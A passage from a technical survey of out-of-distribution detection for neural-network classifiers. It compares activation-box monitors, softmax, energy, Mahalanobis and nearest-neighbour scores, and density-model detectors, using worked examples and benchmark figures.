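In a hypothetical layer with two neurons, four training dogs have activations of (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and one training cat has (8, 1). The network labels a new picture with activations of (2.5, 2.5) "dog". The nearest training dog, at (2, 2), is 0.71 away from the new picture and 6.08 from the cat, so the score is 0.71/6.08, or 0.12. The network also labels an airplane at (7, 3) "dog". The nearest training dog, at (5, 5), is 2.83 away from the airplane and 5 from the cat, so the score is 2.83/5, or 0.57.

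The denominator adjusts for how far apart the classes are, so a deviation of 2.83 matters more when another class is close by. The measure is therefore good at finding inputs near the border between two classes, but less sensitive to strange inputs when the known classes are far apart. The monitor also has to store the activations of the training examples and search them for every new input.

### Boxes around normal activations

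A box monitor needs much less storage. It records only the lowest and highest value of each monitored neuron over the training examples. For $n$ neurons with activations $a_j(x)$ and a set $C$ of training examples, the box is

$$B(C) = \prod_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\min_{x \in C} a_j(x),\; \max_{x \in C} a_j(x)\Big]$$

An input whose activations fall outside the box raises an alarm. For the four dogs in the training set, each neuron's activation ranges from 1 to 5, so the box is a square. The airplane at (7, 3) falls outside because its first value is above 5.

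But the activations for the training dogs lie along a diagonal, and the box also includes the empty corners on either side. Suppose the network labels a truck "dog", with activations of (1.5, 4.5). The box accepts the truck because each value is normal on its own, even though the combination is strange.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling's original 2020 method reduces this problem by dividing each class's training examples into clusters and drawing one box per cluster. With the dogs in two clusters, one box runs from 1 to 2 on both neurons and the other from 4 to 5. The truck is now outside both boxes, but so is the ordinary dog at (2.5, 2.5), in the gap between them.

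Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a score. They count how many monitored values lie outside a box, or add up how far outside they lie, and use the result for the closest box. The two-neuron example shows how these scores can differ:

| Input labelled "dog" | Activations | One box | Two boxes: values outside | Two boxes: total distance |
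|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2.5, 2.5) | inside | 2 | 1.0 |
| Truck | (1.5, 4.5) | inside | 1 | 2.5 |
| Airplane | (7, 3) | outside | 2 | 3.0 |

A distance threshold of 2 accepts the dog and rejects the other two inputs. The count is misleading here because it treats small and large deviations alike and covers only two values. In a real network with hundreds of monitored values, the count and the distance performed about equally well.

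Yahiaoui and colleagues made three other changes. First, they monitor convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the picture, whereas the 2020 method monitors only one fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives all the values of the previous layer. Monitoring every position would make the boxes too sensitive to an object's location, so they record each filter's lowest and highest response and the fraction of positions where the response is positive. Second, they form the clusters from these fractions alone, because clustering on all the values would be difficult, and they use about seventy clusters per class on CIFAR-10. Third, they weight the score for each class by the probability the network gives to that class. If the network gives similar probabilities to "dog" and "wolf", the monitor checks both sets of boxes.

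They tested the method on OpenOOD with networks that they did not retrain. The results below are for the distance score with this weighting:

| Known classes | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.951 | 0.908 | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.803 | 57% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.951 | 0.841 | 57% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.951 | 0.779 | 68% |

Boxes are therefore still competitive, and on far-OOD inputs they matched or beat most of the other methods in the comparison. Near-OOD inputs remain a serious problem, because with a thousand known classes the monitor accepts about two-thirds of them (an FPR@95 of 68%). It did better on transformers, where the count score reached near-OOD AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83 and outperformed every other method in the comparison.

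A Gaussian monitor replaces each neuron's lowest and highest value with its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and treats a value as normal if it lies between $\mu_j - k\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j + k\sigma_j$. For the first neuron of the four dogs, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.6, so $k = 2$ gives a range of roughly −0.2 to 6.2. One mislabelled photograph among thousands can stretch a box far, but it hardly changes a mean or standard deviation. The monitor would still accept the truck, because it checks each neuron separately. Mahalanobis scores correct for this by measuring how the neurons vary together, and nearest-neighbour scores do so by comparing whole sets of activations.

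Boxes are also useful in formal verification, where engineers try to prove that a network will never give a certain output. Proving this for every possible input is usually infeasible. Engineers can instead prove it for all activations inside a box and have the monitor check at run time that the activations stay there. An alarm means that the proof doesn't apply to the current input, though the output may still be correct.

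### Where the monitors fail

All of these monitors depend on the network producing unfamiliar activations for unfamiliar inputs, which training does not guarantee. If an image of an airplane produces the same activations as an image of a dog at every monitored layer, none of these monitors can detect it, however well they model the training data.

Monitoring earlier layers, which retain more of the original picture, can help mainly with far-OOD inputs. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added three more layers to their monitor for CIFAR-100, the far-OOD AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.900, but the near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.771. Near-OOD pictures have much the same edges and textures as the known classes, so the extra layers added mostly noise.

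The monitors also need training data that represent normal use. SelfChecker is built on the assumption that deployed inputs come from a distribution similar to that of the training and validation data, and Pinconschi and colleagues consider monitors of this kind applicable mainly to such inputs. This is a problem for the case for run-time checking, which rests on inputs that nobody foresaw. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker caught many ordinary mistakes, but the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the results are little evidence that it would catch something unforeseen, such as a bear in the street.

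Xiao and colleagues later tried to relax this assumption with SelfChecker++. It adds a generative network that learns the distribution of the training data and replaces a suspicious picture with a similar one from that distribution. On ordinary test pictures, SelfChecker++ caught 63.10% of wrong predictions and raised false alarms on 5.77% of correct ones. SelfChecker had averaged 60.56% and 2.04% on a slightly smaller set of pairings, so the gain in detection was small and the false-alarm rate more than doubled. SelfChecker++ also caught about 70% of adversarial examples, which SelfChecker had not been designed to detect.

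Known failures can also influence a monitor that supposedly learns only from normal data. SelfChecker fits its densities to the training set, but it chooses its voting layers by how well they catch the network's mistakes on the validation set. If those mistakes are mostly cats that look like dogs, the chosen layers may catch that confusion well and anything else poorly. Breitenstein and colleagues' warning then applies to SelfChecker, although less strongly than to a detector trained entirely on anomalies. Yahiaoui and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their settings without OpenOOD's validation data, after finding that most choices made little difference. Their monitor still needs an alarm threshold, and normal data can be used to estimate how many false alarms a threshold will cause but not how many unknown anomalies it will miss.

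## Detectors that read the model's outputs and features

SelfChecker needs a lot of memory because it models activations throughout the network. Most detectors from machine learning research need much less. These detectors, called post-hoc, compute a score from a trained network's features, logits or both, without changing its weights. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that engineers use them more than any other kind, because the best networks come pretrained on huge datasets, some of them private, and few teams could repeat that training.

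In the formulas that follow, a higher score means a more anomalous input, so some signs differ from those in the original papers.

### Maximum softmax probability

The oldest of these scores is 1 minus the highest softmax probability, the score used in the cat-and-dog table. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline for other methods to beat. It needs no stored data and no extra computation, since the network already calculates the probabilities.

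Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that softmax probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the network was usually even more confident about real digits. A detector only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, so it can work even when the probabilities are far too high.

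Detection gets worse as out-of-distribution inputs become more like the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. The AUROC for detecting words from outside the newspaper was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this baseline still tends to match the best methods, even on more sophisticated benchmarks.

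### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, added two steps to the baseline and called the result ODIN. One divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the highest probability depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 8 for "dog", 6 for "cat" and −4 for "truck", and an unfamiliar image gets 5, 2.3 and 2.3. The highest probability is 0.88 for both images. With $T = 10$, it is 0.47 for the dog and 0.40 for the unfamiliar image, because a high temperature makes the score depend on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 7 for the dog and 2.7 for the unfamiliar image.

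Liang and colleagues found that, in real networks, the logits other than the largest tend to be closer together for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. A dog, for example, looks like a cat but nothing like a truck, so an image of a dog produces very different logits for those two classes. Raising the softmax temperature above 100 brought little further improvement in detection.

The other step changes the picture slightly:

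$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

Like the search step of adversarial training, this moves every pixel a little, but in the direction that makes the network more confident in the label it predicted. For a small $\varepsilon$, $\log S$ rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels, and this sum tends to be larger for in-distribution images. If two images both score 0.40 and their sums are 100 and 20, then $\varepsilon = 0.001$ raises their scores to 0.44 and 0.41.

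The second step roughly triples the computation per image, which is a large increase for this kind of method, because the computer has to run the network, work backwards to get the gradients, and run the network again.

ODIN also needs examples of anomalies. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and tested on the rest. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives a separate $\varepsilon$ for every dataset in the benchmark. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered, but engineers who deploy a network have no sample of the anomalies it will receive.

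With this tuning, ODIN lowered the FPR@95 of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from 34.7% to 4.3% on one set of OOD images. In other tests, it has helped little or done worse than the plain softmax score. In the OpenOOD results that Yahiaoui and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10, ODIN accepts 58% of far-OOD images and 76% of near-OOD images, while the plain softmax score accepts 32% and 48%. Liang and colleagues had already found that ODIN helped little when the unknown classes were similar to the training classes. When they trained three networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested them on the other 20, the plain softmax score accepted 80% to 84% of the unknown images and ODIN accepted 78% to 81%.

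### Maximum logit and energy

Two simple scores keep the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. The maximum-logit score is $-\max_k z_k$. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Both are as cheap as the softmax score. Three invented inputs to a network with three classes show how the scores differ:

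| Logits | Highest probability | Highest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.991 | 6 | −6.01 |
| (3, −2, −3) | 0.991 | 3 | −3.01 |
| (6, 6, 6) | 0.333 | 6 | −7.10 |

The second set of logits is the first with 3 subtracted from each, so softmax gives both inputs the same probabilities. ODIN's temperature scaling does too, because dividing the logits by $T$ still leaves a constant difference between the two sets. The inputs' energies differ by 3, and an energy threshold of −4.5 would accept the first input and reject the second.

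Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. An ordinary test picture and a photograph of a house number got softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also explain why softmax hides the difference. The logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the highest logit:

$$\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

Normal inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two signals largely cancel when softmax adds them.

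The third row of the table shows a weakness of the energy score. The logits don't indicate which class the input belongs to, yet it has the lowest energy of the three inputs and so looks the most normal. Its maximum logit is the same as the first input's, and only softmax flags it. Energy can be lower than the negative of the highest logit by as much as the logarithm of the number of classes, or 6.9 for a thousand classes, so this effect can be large.

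Liu and colleagues argue that the training loss pushes down the energy of normal inputs. If the network assigns a 90% probability to "dog" for a photo of a dog, the next training step raises the "dog" logit a little and lowers the others by the same total amount. The "dog" logit dominates the sum in the energy formula, so the energy falls. This argument is suggestive, but it doesn't guarantee that normal inputs will have low energy. Adding the same number to every logit of an input leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine how large the logits should be overall. Energy works only if the network happens to produce larger logits for familiar inputs.

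Energy usually outperformed the softmax score in Liu and colleagues' tests. Across six OOD sets, it lowered the average FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%, though softmax had the better AUROC on two of them, house numbers and textures. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, calls energy a parameter-free improvement over softmax. Müller and Hein's much larger comparison does not support this as a general rule. Across 44 networks trained on the thousand ImageNet classes, the average FPR@95 was 53.0% for energy, 52.7% for softmax and 49.0% for the maximum logit.

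### Mahalanobis distance

A network computes its logits from its features with one layer of weights, so the features contain everything the logits do and usually more. Feature-based detectors measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. (Li and colleagues object that unusual features are not the same thing as a different source.)

The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats each class as a cloud of points. It computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class's features $\phi(x)$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for this variation:

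$$M(x) = \min_c \,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The truck that fooled the box monitor shows what the adjustment does. Suppose that a network has two features and that its training dogs are centred on (3, 3). Each feature has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 2, so they usually rise and fall together. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.11 & -0.89 \\ -0.89 & 1.11 \end{pmatrix}$$

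A dog at (4.5, 4.5) and the truck at (1.5, 4.5) are both about 2.1 from the centre in a straight line. The dog differs from the centre by (1.5, 1.5), which gives a Mahalanobis score of 1. The truck differs by (−1.5, 1.5), which gives 9. The truck scores higher because its first feature is low while its second is high, a combination that training dogs almost never show.

The detector scores an input by its distance to the nearest class, whatever label the network gave it. If the training cats are centred on (8, 1), an airplane at (7, 3) is 17.8 from the dogs and 9.1 from the cats, so its score is 9.1.

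The means and the matrix take little storage. A network with 1,024 features and a thousand classes needs about a million numbers for each. Engineers have to run the training data through the network once to estimate them.

### Relative and normalised distances

Some inputs are far from every class for reasons unrelated to their content, such as an odd camera setting. The relative Mahalanobis score, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, tries to remove this effect. It fits one more cloud to all the training data regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to that cloud:

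$$M_{\text{rel}}(x) = M(x) - (\phi(x)-\mu_{\text{all}})^\top\, \Sigma_{\text{all}}^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_{\text{all}})$$

In the example, with equal numbers of dogs and cats, the centre of all the data is (5.5, 2). The truck's distance to the data as a whole is 3.3, so its relative score is 9 − 3.3, or 5.7. The dog's is 1 − 1.8, or −0.8, because it fits its own class better than it fits the data as a whole. Ren and colleagues intended the relative score for near-OOD inputs.

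Müller and Hein noticed that the Mahalanobis detector works well on some networks and badly on others that classify equally well. On NINCO, a near-OOD set, it accepted 31% of the unknown images with one vision transformer and 58% with another, SwinV2-B, which was the more accurate classifier.

They traced the problem to the length of the feature vectors. The formula assumes that the feature vectors of every class form a normally distributed cloud of the same shape. In a space with a thousand dimensions, such vectors would have nearly constant lengths. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied much more, both between classes and within them, and the detector rated images with short feature vectors as in-distribution regardless of their source. This also explains why the detector often accepts blank images. A plain black picture activates few neurons, so its feature vector is short.

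Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

Normalisation scales each feature vector to length 1, so (4, 3) and (0.8, 0.6) both become (0.8, 0.6) and only the direction counts. With SwinV2-B, this reduced the share of NINCO images that the detector accepted from 58% to 31%. Across all 44 networks and five OOD sets, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On three networks, the detector had failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, and after normalisation it failed none.

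Normalisation made the results worse on three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation, and their feature lengths already roughly matched the formula's assumptions. The third was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Discarding length apparently loses some information when length is not causing trouble. The energy score, by contrast, is designed to recover information about size.

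### Distance to the nearest training examples

A cloud with one shape for every class is a strong assumption. The nearest-neighbour detector drops it and compares the new input with the training examples themselves. If $\hat\phi(x_{(k)})$ is the $k$-th closest normalised training vector, the score is

$$D_k(x) = \big\|\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x_{(k)})\big\|_2$$

In the earlier example, the four training dogs are at (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and the training cat is at (8, 1). Normalisation moves all four dogs to the same point, (0.71, 0.71). With $k = 2$, a new dog at (2.5, 2.5) scores 0, the truck at (1.5, 4.5) scores 0.46 and the airplane at (7, 3) scores 0.38. Using the second neighbour instead of the first prevents one stray training picture, such as a truck labelled "dog", from making every similar truck look normal.

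The detector can fit clusters of any shape, but it must store the training features. For a million images with 1,024 features each, these take up about 4 gigabytes, compared with about 8 megabytes for the Mahalanobis detector. Yahiaoui and colleagues add that engineers must maintain a searchable index and update it whenever the training data change.

The extra storage for nearest neighbours can be worthwhile on small problems. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours has a near-OOD AUROC of 0.906, against 0.880 for softmax and 0.842 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. With a thousand ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50, its near-OOD AUROC is 0.711, worse than softmax's 0.760.

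### ViM

Features can contain evidence that the logits lack. Suppose a network has three features, and its training pictures vary widely in the first two but hardly at all in the third. The third feature is then little help in classifying those pictures, so assume the last layer gives it zero weight. A dog with features (4, 3, 0) and an airplane with features (4, 3, 2) get identical logits, and no score computed from the logits can tell them apart.

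ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two kinds of evidence. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, and measures the residual $r(x)$, the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them. It scales the length of the residual to the size of a typical logit and treats the result as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. Ranking inputs by the probability of that class is equivalent to ranking them by

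$$V(x) = \alpha\,\|r(x)\|_2 + E(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the scaling factor, which comes from the training data. If the dog and the airplane both have an energy of −6 and $\alpha$ is 1.5, the dog scores −6 and the airplane, with a residual of 2, scores −3.

ViM stores only the directions and one number. It can miss an anomaly that differs from the training data along directions in which normal pictures also vary, because the residual is then small. A wolf probably differs from a dog in this way. The OpenOOD results fit this explanation. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ViM has an AUROC of 0.927 on far-OOD images, above softmax's 0.852, but 0.721 on near-OOD images, below softmax's 0.760.

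### Clipping and pruning activations

Some unfamiliar images produce a few extremely high activations, which inflate the logits and make the network overconfident. ReAct limits the damage by capping every feature at a threshold $c$ before the last layer, and then computing the energy:

$$\tilde z = W \min\big(\phi(x),\, c\big) + b$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the last layer. Suppose the "dog" logit is the sum of three features. A dog with features (3, 3, 2) gets a logit of 8, while an airplane with features (1, 1, 9) gets a higher one, 11. Capping each feature at 3 leaves the dog's logit at 8 and lowers the airplane's to 5. Engineers choose the cap from the training activations, for instance so that 90% of them lie below it. Once the cap is set, the method adds almost no computation.

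Among related methods, ASH sets most of the smaller activations to zero and usually enlarges the rest, while SCALE enlarges activations without removing any. DICE keeps only the last-layer weights that contribute most.

In a convolutional network, each feature is the average response of one filter over the whole picture. A filter that responds with 0, 0, 0 and 8 at four positions therefore produces the same feature as one that responds with 2 everywhere, although the first has a much higher peak. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses the responses before the network averages them. It computes the average, the standard deviation or the peak for every filter, caps the values, adds them up, and multiplies an existing score by the total.

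Hassan and colleagues tested these methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using four OOD sets. The average FPR@95 was 65% for softmax, 57% for energy, 36% for DICE, 31% for ReAct, 23% for ASH and 22% for SCALE. Catalyst combined with ReAct reached 17%. Catalyst's improvement was much smaller on the near-OOD task of distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where it barely beat SCALE.

### Which detectors lead

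The OpenOOD figures below, from Yahiaoui and colleagues, are AUROCs for networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested on the benchmark's three far-OOD and two near-OOD sets. Swin-T is a small vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | Swin-T, far | Swin-T, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.863 | 0.768 |
| ODIN | 0.895 | 0.748 | 0.733 | 0.682 |
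| Mahalanobis | 0.743 | 0.554 | 0.915 | 0.752 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.770 | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.902 | 0.711 | 0.894 | 0.716 |
| ViM | 0.927 | 0.721 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| ASH | 0.957 | 0.782 | 0.446 | 0.465 |
| SCALE | 0.965 | 0.814 | not reported | not reported |

Reshaping activations works best on the ResNet-50, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. On the transformer, ASH does worse than guessing, and ViM scores highest on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, the relative Mahalanobis distance has the highest score in the table, but the box monitor scores higher still. The differences between methods on near-OOD images are otherwise fairly small, and none of the scores is good.

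Müller and Hein's results cover more networks and include Mahalanobis++. The figures are FPR@95, averaged over the same five OOD sets. Guessing at random would give 95%.

| Method | Average of 44 networks | SwinV2-B | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.7% | 43.4% | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 35.3% | 75.8% | 48.4% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 35.5% | 95.9% | 47.3% |
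| Energy with ReAct | 51.0% | 30.9% | 99.4% | 42.1% |
| ASH | 90.7% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 40.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 40.0% | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 35.7% | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 41.6% | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 36.9% | 62.5% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 26.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Mahalanobis++ is the safest choice here. It was the best method on 30 of the 44 networks, and it avoids the severe failures that most of the others have on at least one network. The last two columns show how much the results depend on training. Both networks are ResNet-50s, but the second was trained contrastively, which pulls together the features of images from the same class. Energy is useless on the first network and works reasonably well on the second, while the reverse is true of the plain Mahalanobis distance.

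ReAct's 99.4% on the ordinary ResNet-50 is hard to reconcile with the 31% that Hassan and colleagues report for the same architecture. The two studies used different OOD sets and probably different trained weights, and such differences often change how detectors rank. An engineer who picks a detector from a published table should therefore retest it on the exact network they will deploy.

The choice of network can affect OOD detection more than the choice of detector. With EVA02-L, a large transformer and the most accurate of the 44 networks, the plain softmax score had an FPR@95 of 27.0%, lower than the average for Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis++ reduced it to 17.7%, the best result in the comparison. Müller and Hein found a similar difference between networks with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, where Mahalanobis++ accepted 73% of OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 19% with a transformer pretrained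 on a larger version of ImageNet.

Part of that advantage may be an artefact of the test. Tiny ImageNet, one of the OOD sets used with CIFAR-100, consists of ImageNet pictures, so the pretrained transformer had probably already learned to recognise many of the supposedly unknown classes. A network in a vehicle will not always have seen the unfamiliar objects it meets during pretraining.

These detectors also assume a network that gives one label to a whole image. A car's vision system has to find many objects in one image, and according to Dario and colleagues, researchers have proposed very few OOD detectors for that task. Most of the alternatives are classification scores adapted to the task, and researchers use them mainly as baselines.

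## Detectors that rely on a second model or repeated predictions

If a classifier gives an airplane the same features as a dog, no score computed from those features can separate the two. Engineers can instead train a second model to recognise normal inputs, or collect several predictions for the same input and check whether they agree.

### Density models

A density model learns from the training inputs without their labels. For a new input $x$, it outputs a density $p(x)$, also called the likelihood, which should be high where training examples are common and low where they are rare. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting any input with a low density, because the classifier probably saw few examples like it.

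Glow, a density model for images, passes the image through a reversible function $f$ and computes

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $p_z$ is a simple distribution, usually normal, and the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Training adjusts $f$ to make the training images as likely as possible.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that Glow gave a higher likelihood to images from an unfamiliar dataset than to images from the dataset it was trained on. The figures below are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

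| Glow trained on | New images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value makes a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value.

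Even a well-trained model can fail this way. Suppose pixel values in normal images follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. Leaving out a constant, the log density of a pixel value $v$ is $-v^2/8$, which averages −0.5 for normal images. For anomalous images whose pixels have the same mean but a variance of 1, it averages −0.125. The model assigns these images a higher likelihood because their pixel values are generally closer to the mean, where the density is highest.

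Nalisnick and colleagues think that this is what happens with house numbers, which have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and vary less. For a simplified Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image, they estimated the difference in average log likelihood between the two datasets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{houses}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big)$$

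The three numbers are the differences in pixel variance for the three colour channels, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $p_z$, and the $\alpha$s depend on the learned weights. The $\alpha$s are squared, so they cannot make a term change sign, and the house numbers get a higher likelihood whatever the weights are. The estimate is crude, because it assumes equal means and ignores higher-order terms, but it implies that reducing the variance should raise the likelihood. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, did raise it.

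### Likelihood ratios and typicality

One proposed fix is to subtract the part of the likelihood unrelated to what makes an input normal. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied programs that identify bacteria from their DNA. By one estimate, 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria, so such a program will constantly receive sequences from unknown classes. A density model trained on known bacteria separated them from unknown ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. Its likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. That share varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and it can easily be the same in a known and an unknown species.

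Ren and colleagues therefore trained a second density model on sequences in which they had replaced some letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. The replacements destroy the patterns specific to a species but leave the general composition mostly intact. With the signs arranged so that a higher score is more anomalous, the detector computes

$$R(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p_{\text{normal}}(x)$$

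Suppose a sequence from a known species has log likelihoods of −110 under the background model and −100 under the normal one, while a sequence from an unknown species with a more common mix of letters has −96 and −95. The unknown species has the higher likelihood under the normal model, so that likelihood alone would rank it as more familiar. Subtracting the normal model's log likelihood from the background model's gives −10 for the known species and −1 for the unknown one, which correctly ranks the unknown species as less familiar because a higher score means a less familiar input.

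The method improved detection on both DNA and images. It depends on a good choice of how many letters to replace, which the researchers usually made using a sample of anomalies. For the DNA test, they tuned the method on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested it on bacteria discovered later. This is fairer than tuning on the test anomalies, and they report that simulated anomalies can also work for tuning.

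*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a different repair, a typicality test that rejects inputs whose likelihood is either above or below the usual range for normal data. In the pixel example, a normal image with 3,072 independent pixels almost always has an average log density within about 0.04 of −0.5. The anomalous images average −0.125, so the test would reject them because their likelihood is too high. The test detected the unfamiliar datasets in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

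Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. For example, inputs might have 10,000 independent values, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their length, the square root of the sum of squares, is nearly always close to 100. An input of all zeros has a normal average of 0, but its length of 0 is very unusual. An input of all ones has a length of exactly 100, but its average of 1 is a hundred standard deviations from the expected value. Likelihood corresponds to length in this example, so the typicality test would not flag the input of all ones.

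### A worse density model that detects better

Li and colleagues also doubt that a better density model makes a better detector. In their simplest case, each input is a single number. Normal inputs come from $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies come from $N(2,1)$. The density model is $N(\mu,1)$, where only the mean $\mu$ is adjustable. Ranking inputs by low density is then the same as ranking them by distance from $\mu$.

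The perfect density model has $\mu = 0$. It gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although nearly all the anomalies are positive, so it raises false alarms on negative inputs. If $\mu$ moves far to the left, the distance from $\mu$ grows with $x$, and the detector flags the largest inputs. This is the best possible rule here, even though the model now describes the normal data extremely badly.

The result depends on where the anomalies are, as a calculation of the AUROC for anomalies on either side makes clear:

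| Model mean $\mu$ | Anomalies from $N(2,1)$ | Anomalies from $N(-2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 0.921 | 0.081 |

An engineer who does not know which side the anomalies will come from should keep the accurate model because it has the highest average of the three. The example therefore proves that likelihood is not the best score for a given kind of anomaly, but it is not a reason to prefer inaccurate density models.

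Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. The Mahalanobis detector amounts to a density model of a classifier's features, with a covariance matrix estimated from the training data. As they gradually replaced that matrix with one that ignores how features vary together, the model fitted normal ImageNet features less well but got steadily better at detecting images from other classes. They also trained flow models of several sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The worst-fitting models detected these images poorly, but beyond some point a better fit made detection worse.

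Their general argument uses Bayes' rule. The odds that $x$ is an anomaly are proportional to $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x\mid\text{normal})$, and a density model supplies only the denominator. The denominator also depends on how the data are recorded. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density, but the density of $x^2$ is much higher near 0. Squaring therefore changes which inputs look unlikely, although the inputs are the same. It does not change the ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point. This is an argument for likelihood ratios, as long as the background model resembles the anomalies that will occur.

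A density model can also be accurate about details that are irrelevant to the detection task. Suppose half of the training images show dogs, split evenly among 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, split evenly among 10 breeds. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures the breeds rates every dog as far more anomalous than any cat, which is no help in detecting airplanes.

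### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If it was trained only on normal images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score.

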